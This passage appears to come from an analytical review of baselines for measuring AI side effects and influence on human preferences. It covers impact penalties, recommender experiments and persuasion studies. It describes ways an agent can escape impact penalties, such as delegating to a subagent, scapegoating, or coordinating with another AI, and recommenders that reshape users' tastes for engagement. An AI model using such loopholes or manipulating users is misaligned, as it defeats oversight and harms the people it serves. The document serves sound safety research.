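Turner's post is about a different problem, how to treat effects that depend on what other people do. His earlier penalty, whitelisting, penalized any change outside certain allowed kinds, whoever caused it. This led to what Turner calls clinginess, where an agent has a reason to stop somebody else from breaking a vase because it could lose points if they did.

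In his solution, the agent works through its plan one turn at a time, simulating what happens if it takes the next action and what happens if it stops just before. It is penalized only for effects that appear when it acts and also occur when it completes the whole plan. An agent that pushes a vase off a table and catches it is therefore not penalized, even though the vase would have broken if the agent had stopped halfway. The agent is also no longer penalized for what people choose to do in response.

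That creates an incentive for scapegoating, in which the agent gets someone else to cause the effect. Turner asked how a rule free of value judgements could distinguish an agent that makes a person break a vase at gunpoint from one that does something harmless before a person decides to break a vase. He concluded that there may be a basic tradeoff between clinginess and scapegoating. A commenter was less sure, arguing that an agent penalized for people's reactions might avoid influencing them too much, because freezing everybody in place would itself be a very large effect.

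The same tradeoff appears when AI changes opinions. Suppose a user in the imaginary country asks an assistant about published pay, reads the research and comes to support the norm. The user then persuades three friends who have never used AI. Under a clingy rule, the company is held responsible for all four changes of mind, so it has a reason to discourage users from discussing what they learn. Under a rule that treats each change as the person's own decision, the company is held responsible for none of them, and it could supply campaigners with misleading arguments without worsening its score. If none of the four changes would have happened without the AI, comparing the country with the no-AI world attributes all of them to the AI. That comparison correctly measures the AI's effect, but it doesn't settle how much of that effect the company is responsible for.

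An agent can also build another agent to act for it. In his post on stepwise inaction, Armstrong considers an agent that creates a subagent, a second program with the same goal, and then takes only noops. Because the agent's last action is always a noop, the actual state matches the stepwise baseline and the penalty is zero, at least in a deterministic world. The subagent can then pursue the goal without restraint, as long as it leaves the agent able to keep doing nothing.

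The inaction baseline avoids this failure if the deviation measure looks at facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, because the subagent's actions change those facts regardless of which agent is held responsible. Measures based on what the agent itself can do are weaker. According to Naiff and Goel's summary of Armstrong's findings, a penalty for losing abilities still works when there is a subagent, but the agent can avoid a penalty for gaining abilities by letting the subagent gain them instead.

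Commenters on Armstrong's post disagreed about whether rollouts repair the stepwise baseline. One argued that a forecast made when the agent creates the subagent would include the subagent's later actions, so the agent would be penalized then. The reply was that the agent is penalized only once. A subagent with very fine control over its effects might keep that penalty below the one for almost any other useful action, so building one could still be the way to complete the task with the lowest penalty.

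A company that publishes a model for anyone to download is in a similar position. Other people adapt the model and run it, and the company may never touch it again. If the company reviewed only its own actions each year, it would find nothing after the first year, however much the copies influenced people. A comparison with a world in which the company never published the model would include the copies, but also every decision other people made about how to use them.

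### Three interchangeable assistants

Armstrong and Levinstein warn that several AIs might each have a low impact and still have a large one together. They also describe a way to exploit this, in which two AIs each calculate one of the two coordinates needed to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Each AI plans as if the other were switched off. One coordinate alone can't hit the asteroid, so supplying it counts as low impact, but together the two AIs save the planet.

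A market can hide a joint effect in a similar way. Suppose three firms in the imaginary country offer interchangeable assistants, and each has a third of the users. If any one firm had never launched, its users would have gone to the other two and support would still have reached 60% in year 10, so each firm's own effect is 0. If none of the three had launched, support would have been 50%, so their joint effect is 10 points.

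A regulator could use a joint baseline, the world without any of the three firms. This gives the right total but doesn't divide it among them. If each firm had to answer for all 10 points, it would have a reason to interfere with its competitors' products, as a clingy agent would. If each answered only for its own effect, none would face a penalty, because its users would have heard the same things from a rival.

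Turner's hunch was that a solution to his tradeoff might use "some equivalent of the Shapley value". This is a method from game theory, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. Imagine the participants arriving one at a time, note how much each adds on arrival, and average over every possible order. Three firms can arrive in six orders. The first to arrive adds 10 points and the others add nothing. Each firm comes first in two of the six orders, so its share is

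(10 + 10 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 6 ≈ 3.3 points

The shares add up to 10, and identical firms get identical shares.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, divide a joint penalty among robots by another method. In their example, warehouse robots do no harm individually but block a corridor when several carry large shelves through it at once. A central monitor calculates the joint penalty. It then considers each robot in turn and asks how far the penalty would have fallen if that robot alone had carried something smaller. A robot's blame, before scaling, is

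½ · (largest possible penalty + reduction the robot could have achieved)

plus a tiny constant for numerical reasons. The monitor then scales the blame so that the shares add up to the joint penalty.

These methods give very different results when the firms differ. Suppose firm C redesigns its assistant so that it has no influence on support for the norm. Users still divide evenly among whichever assistants exist, and influence is proportional to the number of users. Two-thirds of users now have an assistant that increases support, so the joint effect is 6.7 points. The table shows the rounded shares. In the last row, the comparison is with a world in which the firm offers a neutral assistant instead of its current one.

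| Method | Each firm, before C's redesign | A and B, after the redesign | C, after the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm never launched | 0 | 1.7 each | −3.3 |
| Shapley value | 3.3 | 4.7 each | −2.8 |
| Rustagi and Saisubramanian | 3.3 | 2.4 each | 1.8 |
| Firm offers a neutral assistant | 3.3 | 3.3 each | 0 |

The first row can mislead a regulator who penalizes absolute differences. If C had never launched, its users would have gone to A and B, and support would have been 3.3 points higher. The regulator would penalize C, the only neutral firm, twice as much as either of the others. The Shapley value gives C credit for keeping users away from its rivals. Rustagi and Saisubramanian's formula penalizes C less than A or B, but not zero, because every participant's blame before scaling includes half of the largest possible penalty, even if that participant could not have reduced the harm.

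The Shapley value also has practical problems. Rustagi and Saisubramanian say it takes too much computation for a few hundred agents. The number of possible combinations, counting the one with no firms, grows from eight with three firms to more than a million with twenty. Even with three firms, a researcher would have to estimate support under the seven combinations that never occurred.

The result also depends on who counts as a participant. If firm A sells one assistant under two brands and the regulator counts the brands as separate firms, each of the four gets 2.5 points and A's total rises from 3.3 to 5. If the regulator counts the public as a participant, on the grounds that no assistant can change minds without users, the public gets 7.5 points and each of the three original firms gets about 0.8. The Shapley value can't be calculated until someone decides whether people are participants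 in their own changes of mind or merely affected by them, which is also the question behind Turner's tradeoff.

The last row of the table avoids most of this by defining inaction differently. The firm still exists and keeps its users, so they don't move to a rival. Rustagi and Saisubramanian similarly imagine a robot with a smaller load rather than no robot. In this example the shares add up to the joint effect before and after the redesign, although they might not if users influenced one another. The method is a version of the trusted default policy, and it has the same weakness as telling a car to follow the road, because someone has to define a neutral assistant. Researchers who study recommendation systems sometimes use random recommendations as a neutral baseline, but a chatbot that answered at random would be useless. An assistant that leaves out the research on published pay isn't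 obviously more neutral than one that includes it.

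## Baselines tested on people's preferences

Krakovna, Turner and their colleagues tested baselines on vases, boxes and dishes of sushi. By 2022, other researchers had begun to apply similar baselines to people's preferences, which are much closer to a society's values. They worked on recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos, posts or products a user sees. A recommender typically receives reward when people click. It can get more clicks by finding what someone already likes, or by shifting their tastes towards something it can supply more easily.

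Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, pointed out that a recommender could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still get a high engagement score. They proposed comparing the user's preferences with two baselines: what the user liked at the start, and what the user would have come to like without the recommender's influence.

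### A recommender scored against two baselines

In the simulation, a user's preferences and each item of content are directions on a circle. Engagement is the dot product x·u of the item x and the user's preferences u, so it is highest when both point the same way. At each step, the recommender offers a list of items and the user picks one, usually one close to their preferences.

Those tastes also change, following a model by the economist Douglas Bernheim and colleagues. Users drift towards preferences they expect the recommender to satisfy, though they are reluctant to give up their current ones. The researchers deliberately gave the recommender an incentive to shift users' tastes. Everyone starts near 130 degrees, but people whose tastes lie near 80 or 270 degrees choose more predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. A myopic recommender, which optimises only the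 next choice, moved users some way from where they would otherwise have gone. A recommender that planned ahead drove them into one small region of the circle.

The deviation measure adds up, over all the steps,

x·u(actual) − x·u(baseline)

Here x is the item the user picked. The total is the engagement that the same items would lose if the user had the baseline preferences instead. u(baseline) is either the user's initial preferences, for the starting-state baseline, or the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that chose items at random. Carroll and colleagues call the changes under this random recommender "natural preference shifts". They consider both baselines safe only in the sense that a large departure from them deserves investigation.

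To penalise departures, they trained recommenders to maximise

x·u(actual) + x·u(initial) + x·u(natural)

with equal weights. This is the familiar r − β · d with a separate penalty for each baseline. Setting both values of β to one third gives the same expression divided by three, which doesn't change which policy is best.

The table shows each recommender's results, averaged over 1,000 simulated users. The last two columns show how much engagement the chosen items would have received from users with the baseline preferences.

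| Recommender | Engagement | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Planning ahead, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the recommender that planned ahead earned the most engagement, but from items that the users' earlier selves would not have valued at all. With the penalty, the score by initial preferences rose from −0.08 to 6.21 and the score by natural preferences from −1.09 to 4.57. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of about 30% that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight, and this left the penalised system behind the plain myopic one. The gains in both preference scores are not very surprising, because the researchers trained the system to raise those scores. Their plots offer some further support,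 since the users' tastes stayed visibly closer to both baselines.

The last row also shows that this measure can be negative, unlike an ordinary distance. Its value there is 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93, so the users' initial preferences would have valued the chosen items more than their actual preferences did. The measure also counts a change in preferences only if it affects how the user values the items they picked. In a richer model than a circle, a recommender could turn someone against opera without penalty if they never picked any opera.

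Scoring a recommender only by the user's initial preferences would bring back interference. The user chooses the items, so the recommender would score best if the user's tastes never changed. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that keeps preferences static, and they combine the baselines partly to hedge against the faults of each.

A real company can't observe its users' preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 recorded histories of what simulated users saw and chose. They assumed that the rule for how preferences lead to choices was known. The model ranked the recommenders correctly, so a regulator could have used it to identify the worst one, the unpenalised recommender that planned ahead. But it greatly understated that recommender's influence, estimating the deviation from natural preferences at 3.53 when the true figure was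 8.58.

A late starting date is a problem here too, since earlier recommenders may already have changed people. To address this, Carroll and colleagues describe inferring a user's initial preferences from later choices, then simulating forward from there with a different recommender. But this method doesn't recover anything else about the user that would have affected how their preferences changed.

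### Is a random recommender the same as no recommender?

Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would have used as their baseline the preferences of someone who could see and absorb all available content and freely decide what to become interested in. Nobody can do that, so they settled for random lists, which at least keep the system from choosing what to show.

But a random recommender still determines what people see. It draws items in proportion to what is available, so if 70% of the videos on a site are about football, about 70% of the feed will be too. Someone with no recommender might instead search for bread recipes, ask a friend or close the site. The supply of videos may also reflect the influence of past recommenders, because video makers have reason to make the kind those recommenders promoted. And the simulated users adapt to whatever they expect to see, including a random mixture.

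The comparison is still useful for ranking recommenders, since all of them are compared with the same reference. But it doesn't measure the total effect of having a recommender, because random recommendations are a default policy, like a car keeping to its lane. Measuring the total effect would require a comparison with a world without a recommender, like the road without the car.

### Removing the incentive instead of penalising change

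In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) tried to train a recommender that gains nothing by changing people's preferences, rather than decide how much change to allow.

"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. Political beliefs are one example. Designers may not know which beliefs would be better, or may think it wrong for a company to rank them. The law can also rule out a reward, as when deliberately moving an asset's price would count as market manipulation.

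A recommendation can lead to clicks along two paths: directly, or by changing the user's preferences in a way that attracts more clicks later. A path-specific objective rewards only effects that don't pass through the delicate part, in this case the preferences. To calculate it, the designer first simulates how preferences would develop after some default action. The designer then simulates the action under consideration, but works out the later clicks using the preferences from the first simulation. The recommender therefore isn't rewarded for making the user easier to please.

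In a small example from the paper, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person standing next to a river blocks the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate and calculate the reward as if the person stayed on the path whatever the agent did. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way.

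If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, because its calculation now starts with the path clear. Farquhar and colleagues count this flexibility as an advantage. But such an objective wouldn't lead an agent to pull the person out. A recommender trained this way has no reason to reverse a change in preferences, whether or not it caused the change. This rules out bad offsetting, but also useful offsetting, such as an agent closing a door it opened.

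The designer still has to estimate how preferences would develop naturally. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three methods.

| Method | Preferences used to work out later clicks | Nearest relative |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Those predicted by a simulation in which a trusted default policy makes the recommendations | Inaction baseline |
| State | Those predicted by a rule about how preferences usually change | Starting state plus a trend |
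| Fixed | Those recorded at one moment | Starting-state baseline |

They prefer the policy method if the designer can simulate the whole system well enough and treat the other two as rougher substitutes. In the general definition, each estimate starts from the state at the time of the decision, much as the stepwise baseline does.

A crude baseline does less harm here than in a side-effect penalty. With fixed preferences, the recommender assumes that users still like what they used to like, so its suggestions may be outdated. But its score doesn't fall when their tastes change, so it has no incentive to prevent the change, even though its baseline is the starting state.

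However, Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone can't identify these path-specific effects beyond a single time step, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions about cause and effect. Designers also have to decide which parts of the world count as people's preferences.

### The drift that remained

Farquhar and colleagues tested all three methods on a simulation by David Krueger and colleagues, with ten types of user and ten types of article. A recommender earns a point for each click. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and all users become slightly more interested in the topics they see. Every ten steps, the training procedure replaces the worst recommenders with copies of the best. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty, because they thought a company may fairly win loyalty through good service.

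After 2,000 steps, users' preferences had drifted less with each of the three methods than with ordinary training. The policy method did slightly better than the others. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

Preferences still drifted, even when a recommender chose topics at random, because users in this simulation come to like what they see. An accurate recommender shows users the same topics more often, so it moves their preferences faster than a random one, even if it gains nothing from the change.

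Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate part is what Farquhar and colleagues call "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare something stable to a puzzle box, which opens when someone presses in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. The preferences in their simulation aren't stable, and real ones may not be either. If the articles that interest someone most also radicalise them, a recommender designed only to pick interesting articles will radicalise them even if it has no incentive to.

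Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable because most people can think for themselves and many influences pull them in different directions. They offer this as a hypothesis and admit that stability can be disproved by a single example but apparently not proved in general. Their reasoning also relies on these influences being varied, so it would be much weaker in a country where most people consulted a few similar assistants.

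The result also bears on natural preference shifts, because the policy method used a random recommender as its default, just as Carroll and colleagues did. At least in this simulation, the random recommender itself changed people's preferences, so the default still included influence from recommendations.

### When the person judging the AI changes too

Both 2022 studies use baseline preferences to judge what a recommender does. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines more closely which preferences to judge by. Ordinary reinforcement learning has one reward function, but the paper's model has a family of them, written R_θ, where θ (theta) stands for a person's cognitive state, including any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect their evaluations. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world, so two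 versions of the same person can disagree about whether an action is good or bad.

The main example is a man called Bob. At each step, an AI can show him conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer, or do nothing, which lets him return to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob gives 10 points to being left alone and −100 to being shown conspiracy theories. As a believer, he gives 100 to being shown conspiracy theories and −100 to being left alone. The table shows total scores over three steps, with Bob starting in his natural state.

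| What the AI does | Judged by Bob as he is at each step | Judged by natural Bob | Judged by believing Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always leaves him alone | 30 | 30 | −300 |
| Always shows conspiracy theories | 100 | −300 | 300 |

A recommender that adds up clicks uses something like the first column of scores, so it does best by converting Bob. Converting him puts it 110 points behind at the first step, but it gains 90 at each later step and is ahead by the third. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for simple cases with two reward functions, where the change can't be reversed. If the AI can earn a higher average reward from the changed person, then maximising current satisfaction over a long enough period always leads it to change them.

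Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences avoids this, but only because he happened to start in his natural state. If he already believes conspiracy theories when he first uses the AI, it will keep showing them to him. If he then stops believing them by chance, it will lead him to believe them again. Retraining may not help, since Bob will ask for the same thing again while he is a believer. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They distinguish it from the value lock-in of a whole society, but expect the two to overlap if people use a system widely and for a long time.

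Such an AI gains nothing from Bob's beliefs themselves. It shows him conspiracy theories because his initial self wanted them, and as a side effect they keep him a believer. The puzzle-box argument has the same gap, because an AI with no incentive to control preferences can still keep them from changing.

Judging an AI by people's initial preferences doesn't always preserve those preferences either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate it once he became one. An AI that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one. His preferences change and he is miserable, but the AI still scores well because it is judged by preferences he no longer has.

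### Eight ways of choosing a judge

Carroll and colleagues compared eight notions of what it means for an AI to serve a person who changes.

| Notion | How it judges the AI | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's state at each moment | Often rewards influence |
| Final reward | By the person's state at the end | Rewards influence even more freely |
| Initial reward | By the person's state at the start | Lock-in, or the poet's misery |
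| Natural shifts reward | By the states the person would have had if the AI had done nothing | Can repeat the poet's misery |
| Constrained real-time reward | By the current state, but preferences must develop as they would without the AI | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | By the current state, looking one step ahead | Still allows some influence, and limits what the AI can do |
| Privileged reward | By one state chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
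| ParetoUD | Every possible state must rate the AI at least as highly as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Three of these depend on an inaction baseline. Natural shifts reward is closest to the natural baseline of 2022. At each step, it weights every reward function by the chance that the person would have held it if the AI had done nothing. This allows for ordinary growth, but it doesn't help Derek. Left alone, he would never have become a poet and would still have wanted to be one, so he would have approved of an outcome that he actually hates. By analogy, people in a world without AI might welcome a change that people who live with it regret.

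Constrained real-time reward uses the baseline as a strict limit. Each way a person's preferences could develop must be as likely with the AI as without it. In all five examples for which the researchers list a solution, the AI does nothing. The limit would also prevent a tutor from making a pupil interested in chemistry, or a therapy program from helping someone think differently.

ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", permits influence if none of the person's possible selves would rather have had no AI. It then excludes any permitted option if another is better for one self and no worse for the others. Bob's natural self objects to conspiracy theories, so the AI leaves him alone. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all agree that staying stuck is worst, so the AI may encourage either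 career. However, inaction always meets the first condition, and it may be the only option that does when a person's possible selves disagree strongly.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight notions either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are small and use numbers the researchers chose, so they show that each notion can fail but not how often it would fail with real people. They also don't rule out a better ninth notion, although one further example makes a formula that works everywhere seem less likely. In it, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge beforehand and is glad of it afterwards. The numbers are the same as in Bob's case, yet many people would approve of the trainer and not of the conspiracy theories. Telling the two cases apart requires a judgement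 about which influence is legitimate, and the reward functions don't contain one.

What counts as inaction is also unsettled. In one example, the AI chooses between showing news and clickbait, and the researchers treat showing news as inaction, a choice they admit is somewhat arbitrary. They defend inaction as a tool for theory, and say designers should be especially careful about influence wherever they can't define inaction.

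### An influence budget

If forbidding all influence makes an AI useless, another option is to limit it. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) start from the view that people form their preferences partly through using technology, so some influence is unavoidable. They propose several constraints on an AI that tries to improve people's wellbeing. One, "bounded influence", limits how far its users' preferences may depart from a reference path.

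The designer chooses a baseline policy and compares average preferences at each time step t:

Δ(t) = distance between average preferences under the AI's policy and under the baseline policy

The AI may use a policy only if

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Here δ (delta) is the limit for each step and B is the total budget up to the final step, T. The baseline policy can vary with the setting. It might be minimal intervention in one setting and what a human tutor would do in education.

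Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but their formula uses it to limit the distance from the baseline. An AI could therefore reach the limit in one step and stay there. A speed limit would cap how much Δ grows from one step to the next.

The total budget's effect is less obvious because a lasting change counts against it again at every step. Suppose a regulator gives the company in the imaginary country a total budget of 20, with one step per year, and measures the gap in support between the actual country and the no-AI world.

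| End of year | Gap in points | Budget used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 6 | 6 | 21 |

The company exceeds the budget in year 6. If it notices the problem at the end of year 5, it has 5 left in the budget for the next five years, so the gap can average only 1 point over that period. To achieve this, it must quickly persuade about 4% of adults to stop supporting the norm, so the budget creates the same incentive for bad offsetting as the inaction baseline.

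The budget also treats passing and lasting influence in a questionable way. A false rumour that shifts support by 6 points for three years uses 18 point-years, while good evidence that shifts it by 2 points for ten years uses 20. A separate constraint in the same proposal forbids an AI to increase factual errors in the beliefs behind people's preferences. This would stop the rumour, but the evidence would still use just as much of the budget.

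Because the budget compares averages, an AI could also polarise people without using any of it. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 definition of influence doesn't have this fault, because it compares the probabilities of whole histories of preferences.

Kanwal and Tran present their framework as a sketch. They report no experiment with it and do not specify the distance measure, the baseline policy or the sizes of both limits. They also concede that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where people's preferences were already on a harmful path, as with addiction or discrimination. In such cases, a strict budget would stop an AI from reducing the harm.

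### From one user to a population

Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2024 that their model could easily extend to a society by treating the society's combined preferences as one changing reward function. Kanwal and Tran are more cautious, because people who share an environment shape one another's preferences. The reasoning below applies the single-user baselines to the imaginary country and supports the more cautious view.

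Limiting the change in each person's attitudes doesn't prevent a shift across society. Suppose an AI may move each adult's attitude to the norm by at most 3 points on a scale of 100. If it moves everyone up by 3 points, the national average rises by 3 points, although no individual has exceeded the limit. A cap on the national average alone would miss polarisation, so a regulator would have to watch individuals, the average and the spread.

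Starting-state baselines are also harder to define for a country than for Bob, whose initial preferences were all his own. Some of the people who held a country's initial preferences have since died, and a child born after the release never had any preferences from before it. For that child, Farquhar and colleagues' fixed method could record only preferences formed in a society with AI.

Agreement among all possible selves was barely achievable for Taylor and is almost impossible for millions of people. Under ParetoUD, one person with a single possible state that prefers inaction could block a change that everyone else wanted. A voting rule would remove this veto, but the AI could then gain by influencing the voters.

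The most important difference for anyone trying to measure AI's influence is the one that also weakens tests of new releases: people without the AI still live among people who use it. The users in the 2022 simulation of Carroll and colleagues responded to a recommender but not to one another, whereas Tomašev and colleagues did include social contacts in their model. A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that in year 10, using the AI directly raises an adult's chance of supporting the norm by 5 percentage points. Suppose also that each adult picks up half of the average shift among everyone else. If x is the total shift when everyone uses the AI, then

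x = 5 + x/2

so x is 10, and support rises from 50% to 60% as before. Now take the AI away from one person. They lose the direct effect of 5 points but still pick up 5 from the people around them, so their chance of supporting the norm is 55%. An experiment that compared this person with ordinary users would find a difference of 5 points, half of what the AI had done to the country.

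## Which baselines real studies of AI influence on opinion use

Researchers have begun to run experiments on how AI changes people's opinions, and each needs something to compare the AI's users with. Their choices are analogous to the three baselines in side-effect penalties, though the researchers don't use those terms. A survey that asks people the same question before and after they use a chatbot has a starting-state baseline. An experiment that randomly gives an AI to some people and not to others has a small-scale inaction baseline, because the people without the AI show roughly how the others would have answered without it. A test that compares a new version of an AI with the old one has a stepwise baseline.

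With random assignment, background changes such as a scandal reach both groups, so they don't affect the difference between them. But the meaning of that difference depends on what the control group does, and in several recent experiments the control group also uses an AI.

### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot platform and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For one group of 1,422, they added a hidden instruction telling the chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups, 1,738 people in total, kept the ordinary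 chatbot. Eight weeks later, one of these two groups, with 632 people, had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds about basic income, while everyone else chatted with a chatbot about autumn.

The hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how much answers vary from person to person. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, or about half a point on a five-point scale. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the shifts would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points, though the smaller shift is too small to distinguish from zero.

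The hidden version had little effect partly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It raised the subject in about 3.4% of its conversations with the group, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform midway through. Among people who heard the chatbot's arguments, the estimated effect was still only 0.068. A sentence or two in passing probably persuades less than a whole discussion.

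The comparison behind the 0.034 is stepwise. Both groups used the same chatbot, with or without one instruction, so the result measures what a company would change by adding that instruction, not what the chatbot was already doing to people. The control group also had plenty of contact with AI. Velez and colleagues asked people who already used an assistant to bring over a file of their preferences, and paid everyone to hold at least ten conversations a week.

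*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) is closer to a test of one model against another. Researchers randomly assigned people to different language models, including models with different kinds of further training, and measured participants' political attitudes before and after. This comparison can show which model persuades more, but it too misses effects that all the models share.

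### A chat about something else

Another common control condition is a conversation with an AI about an unrelated topic. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, people rated a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a topic unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included world champion debaters and professional canvassers, but the AI was more persuasive than any of these groups.

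The researchers surveyed 2,782 people again five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

The human persuaders provide a second baseline. If a campaign replaces its canvassers with an AI, the relevant comparison is between talking with the AI and talking with a canvasser, and the lasting difference is 1.5 points rather than 1.9. Even without AI, people would encounter other persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues note that working out AI's net effect on society requires knowing how often AI persuasion replaces other persuasion and how often it replaces none. They leave that question to future research.

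A control task can itself also change minds. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) had Americans argue assigned sides of political issues, either with a chatbot or in a writing exercise without AI. The paper describes the writing as taking considerable mental effort and cautions that it was not "a trivial placebo". If the writing shifts people's attitudes, the comparison shows only how the chatbot's effect differs from that of the exercise.

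Moral judgments are closer than policy opinions to what this subject calls values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. Each person then discussed four cases with a chatbot instructed to shift their ratings and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions, so participants served as their own controls.

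When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and two weeks later it was 6.8. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, although that result comes from only 26 people. Ratings of the control cases hardly changed. Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing, which suggests that they didn't notice the attempt to influence them.

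However, the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and extreme answers tend to drift the same way when people answer a second time. The control cases started near the middle of the scale on average, so they would not have revealed this drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out, but the sample is small, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

### Writing with AI, and reading the result

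Co-writing experiments have a control group that is closer to a no-AI baseline, because some participants write alone. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) is an early example, which Tomašev and colleagues cite as evidence of AI's influence. In this randomised experiment, people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side.

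In *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues reanalysed 1,291 of those writing sessions, 462 of them without AI, to see how the influence worked. People who saw suggestions about a topic were more likely to write about it, even after the researchers accounted for suggested text that people had simply accepted. In 19 new interviews, writers said suggestions appeared before they had worked out their own ideas. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". The writers still felt in full control because they could always edit the text. Users don't know what they would have written without the AI, so asking them whether it influenced them is a poor substitute for a control group.

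People who never use AI can still read what it helped to write. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political propositions, then to edit an AI's version until it reflected their opinion. The writers changed the AI's text only 23% of the time. Other people, who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI, rated the views of the writers of the AI-assisted versions as 4.5 points more extreme on a scale of 0 to 100.

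In a later experiment with 7,996 readers, the AI-assisted paragraphs also moved readers' own opinions 1.41 points further than the human-written ones did. The researchers measured opinions right after people read the paragraphs, so it's unclear how long the effect lasts. The baseline is a paragraph that a person wrote without help, so the figure shows what AI adds to an argument that readers might have met anyway.

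### Judging a conversation without a control group

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) rated conversations instead of comparing groups of people. They used an automated classifier to score 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for their potential to disempower users, defined as leading them to believe false things, make value judgments that are not authentically theirs, or act against their own values.

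The reference point is therefore the user's own deeper values, not a control group's. In one example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. They know the forest matters ecologically, but during a conversation with an assistant they come under pressure to put economic needs first. If their new judgment doesn't fit what they care about, the conversation has distorted it. A classifier can't measure what they care about, so it flags warning signs, such as a user handing a moral judgment over to the assistant.

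Severe potential for disempowerment appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but this figure doesn't measure how many people's values changed. The researchers found some users who sent messages the AI had drafted and later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Approval at the time can be misleading. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, so a classifier that treated approval as endorsement would have passed many of the conversations that worried the researchers.

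Sharma and colleagues also looked at conversations on which users had left feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, particularly after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The baseline here is a starting state, so other changes over the period could explain the rise. Different people may have been leaving feedback by the end, or users may have come to trust AI more, so the researchers don't attribute the rise to any model version.

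### When AI reaches the control group

A control group represents a no-AI world only if AI doesn't reach it. Once AI is widespread, members of the control group may use it themselves, talk to people who use it, and live under institutions it has changed.

Researchers have found people in control groups using AI. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 31% of the control group left the web page during the task. The researchers estimated that 13% of the group had used AI, based on direct evidence of use and sudden jumps in the length of people's answers. They describe their results as conservative because such use makes the two groups more alike.

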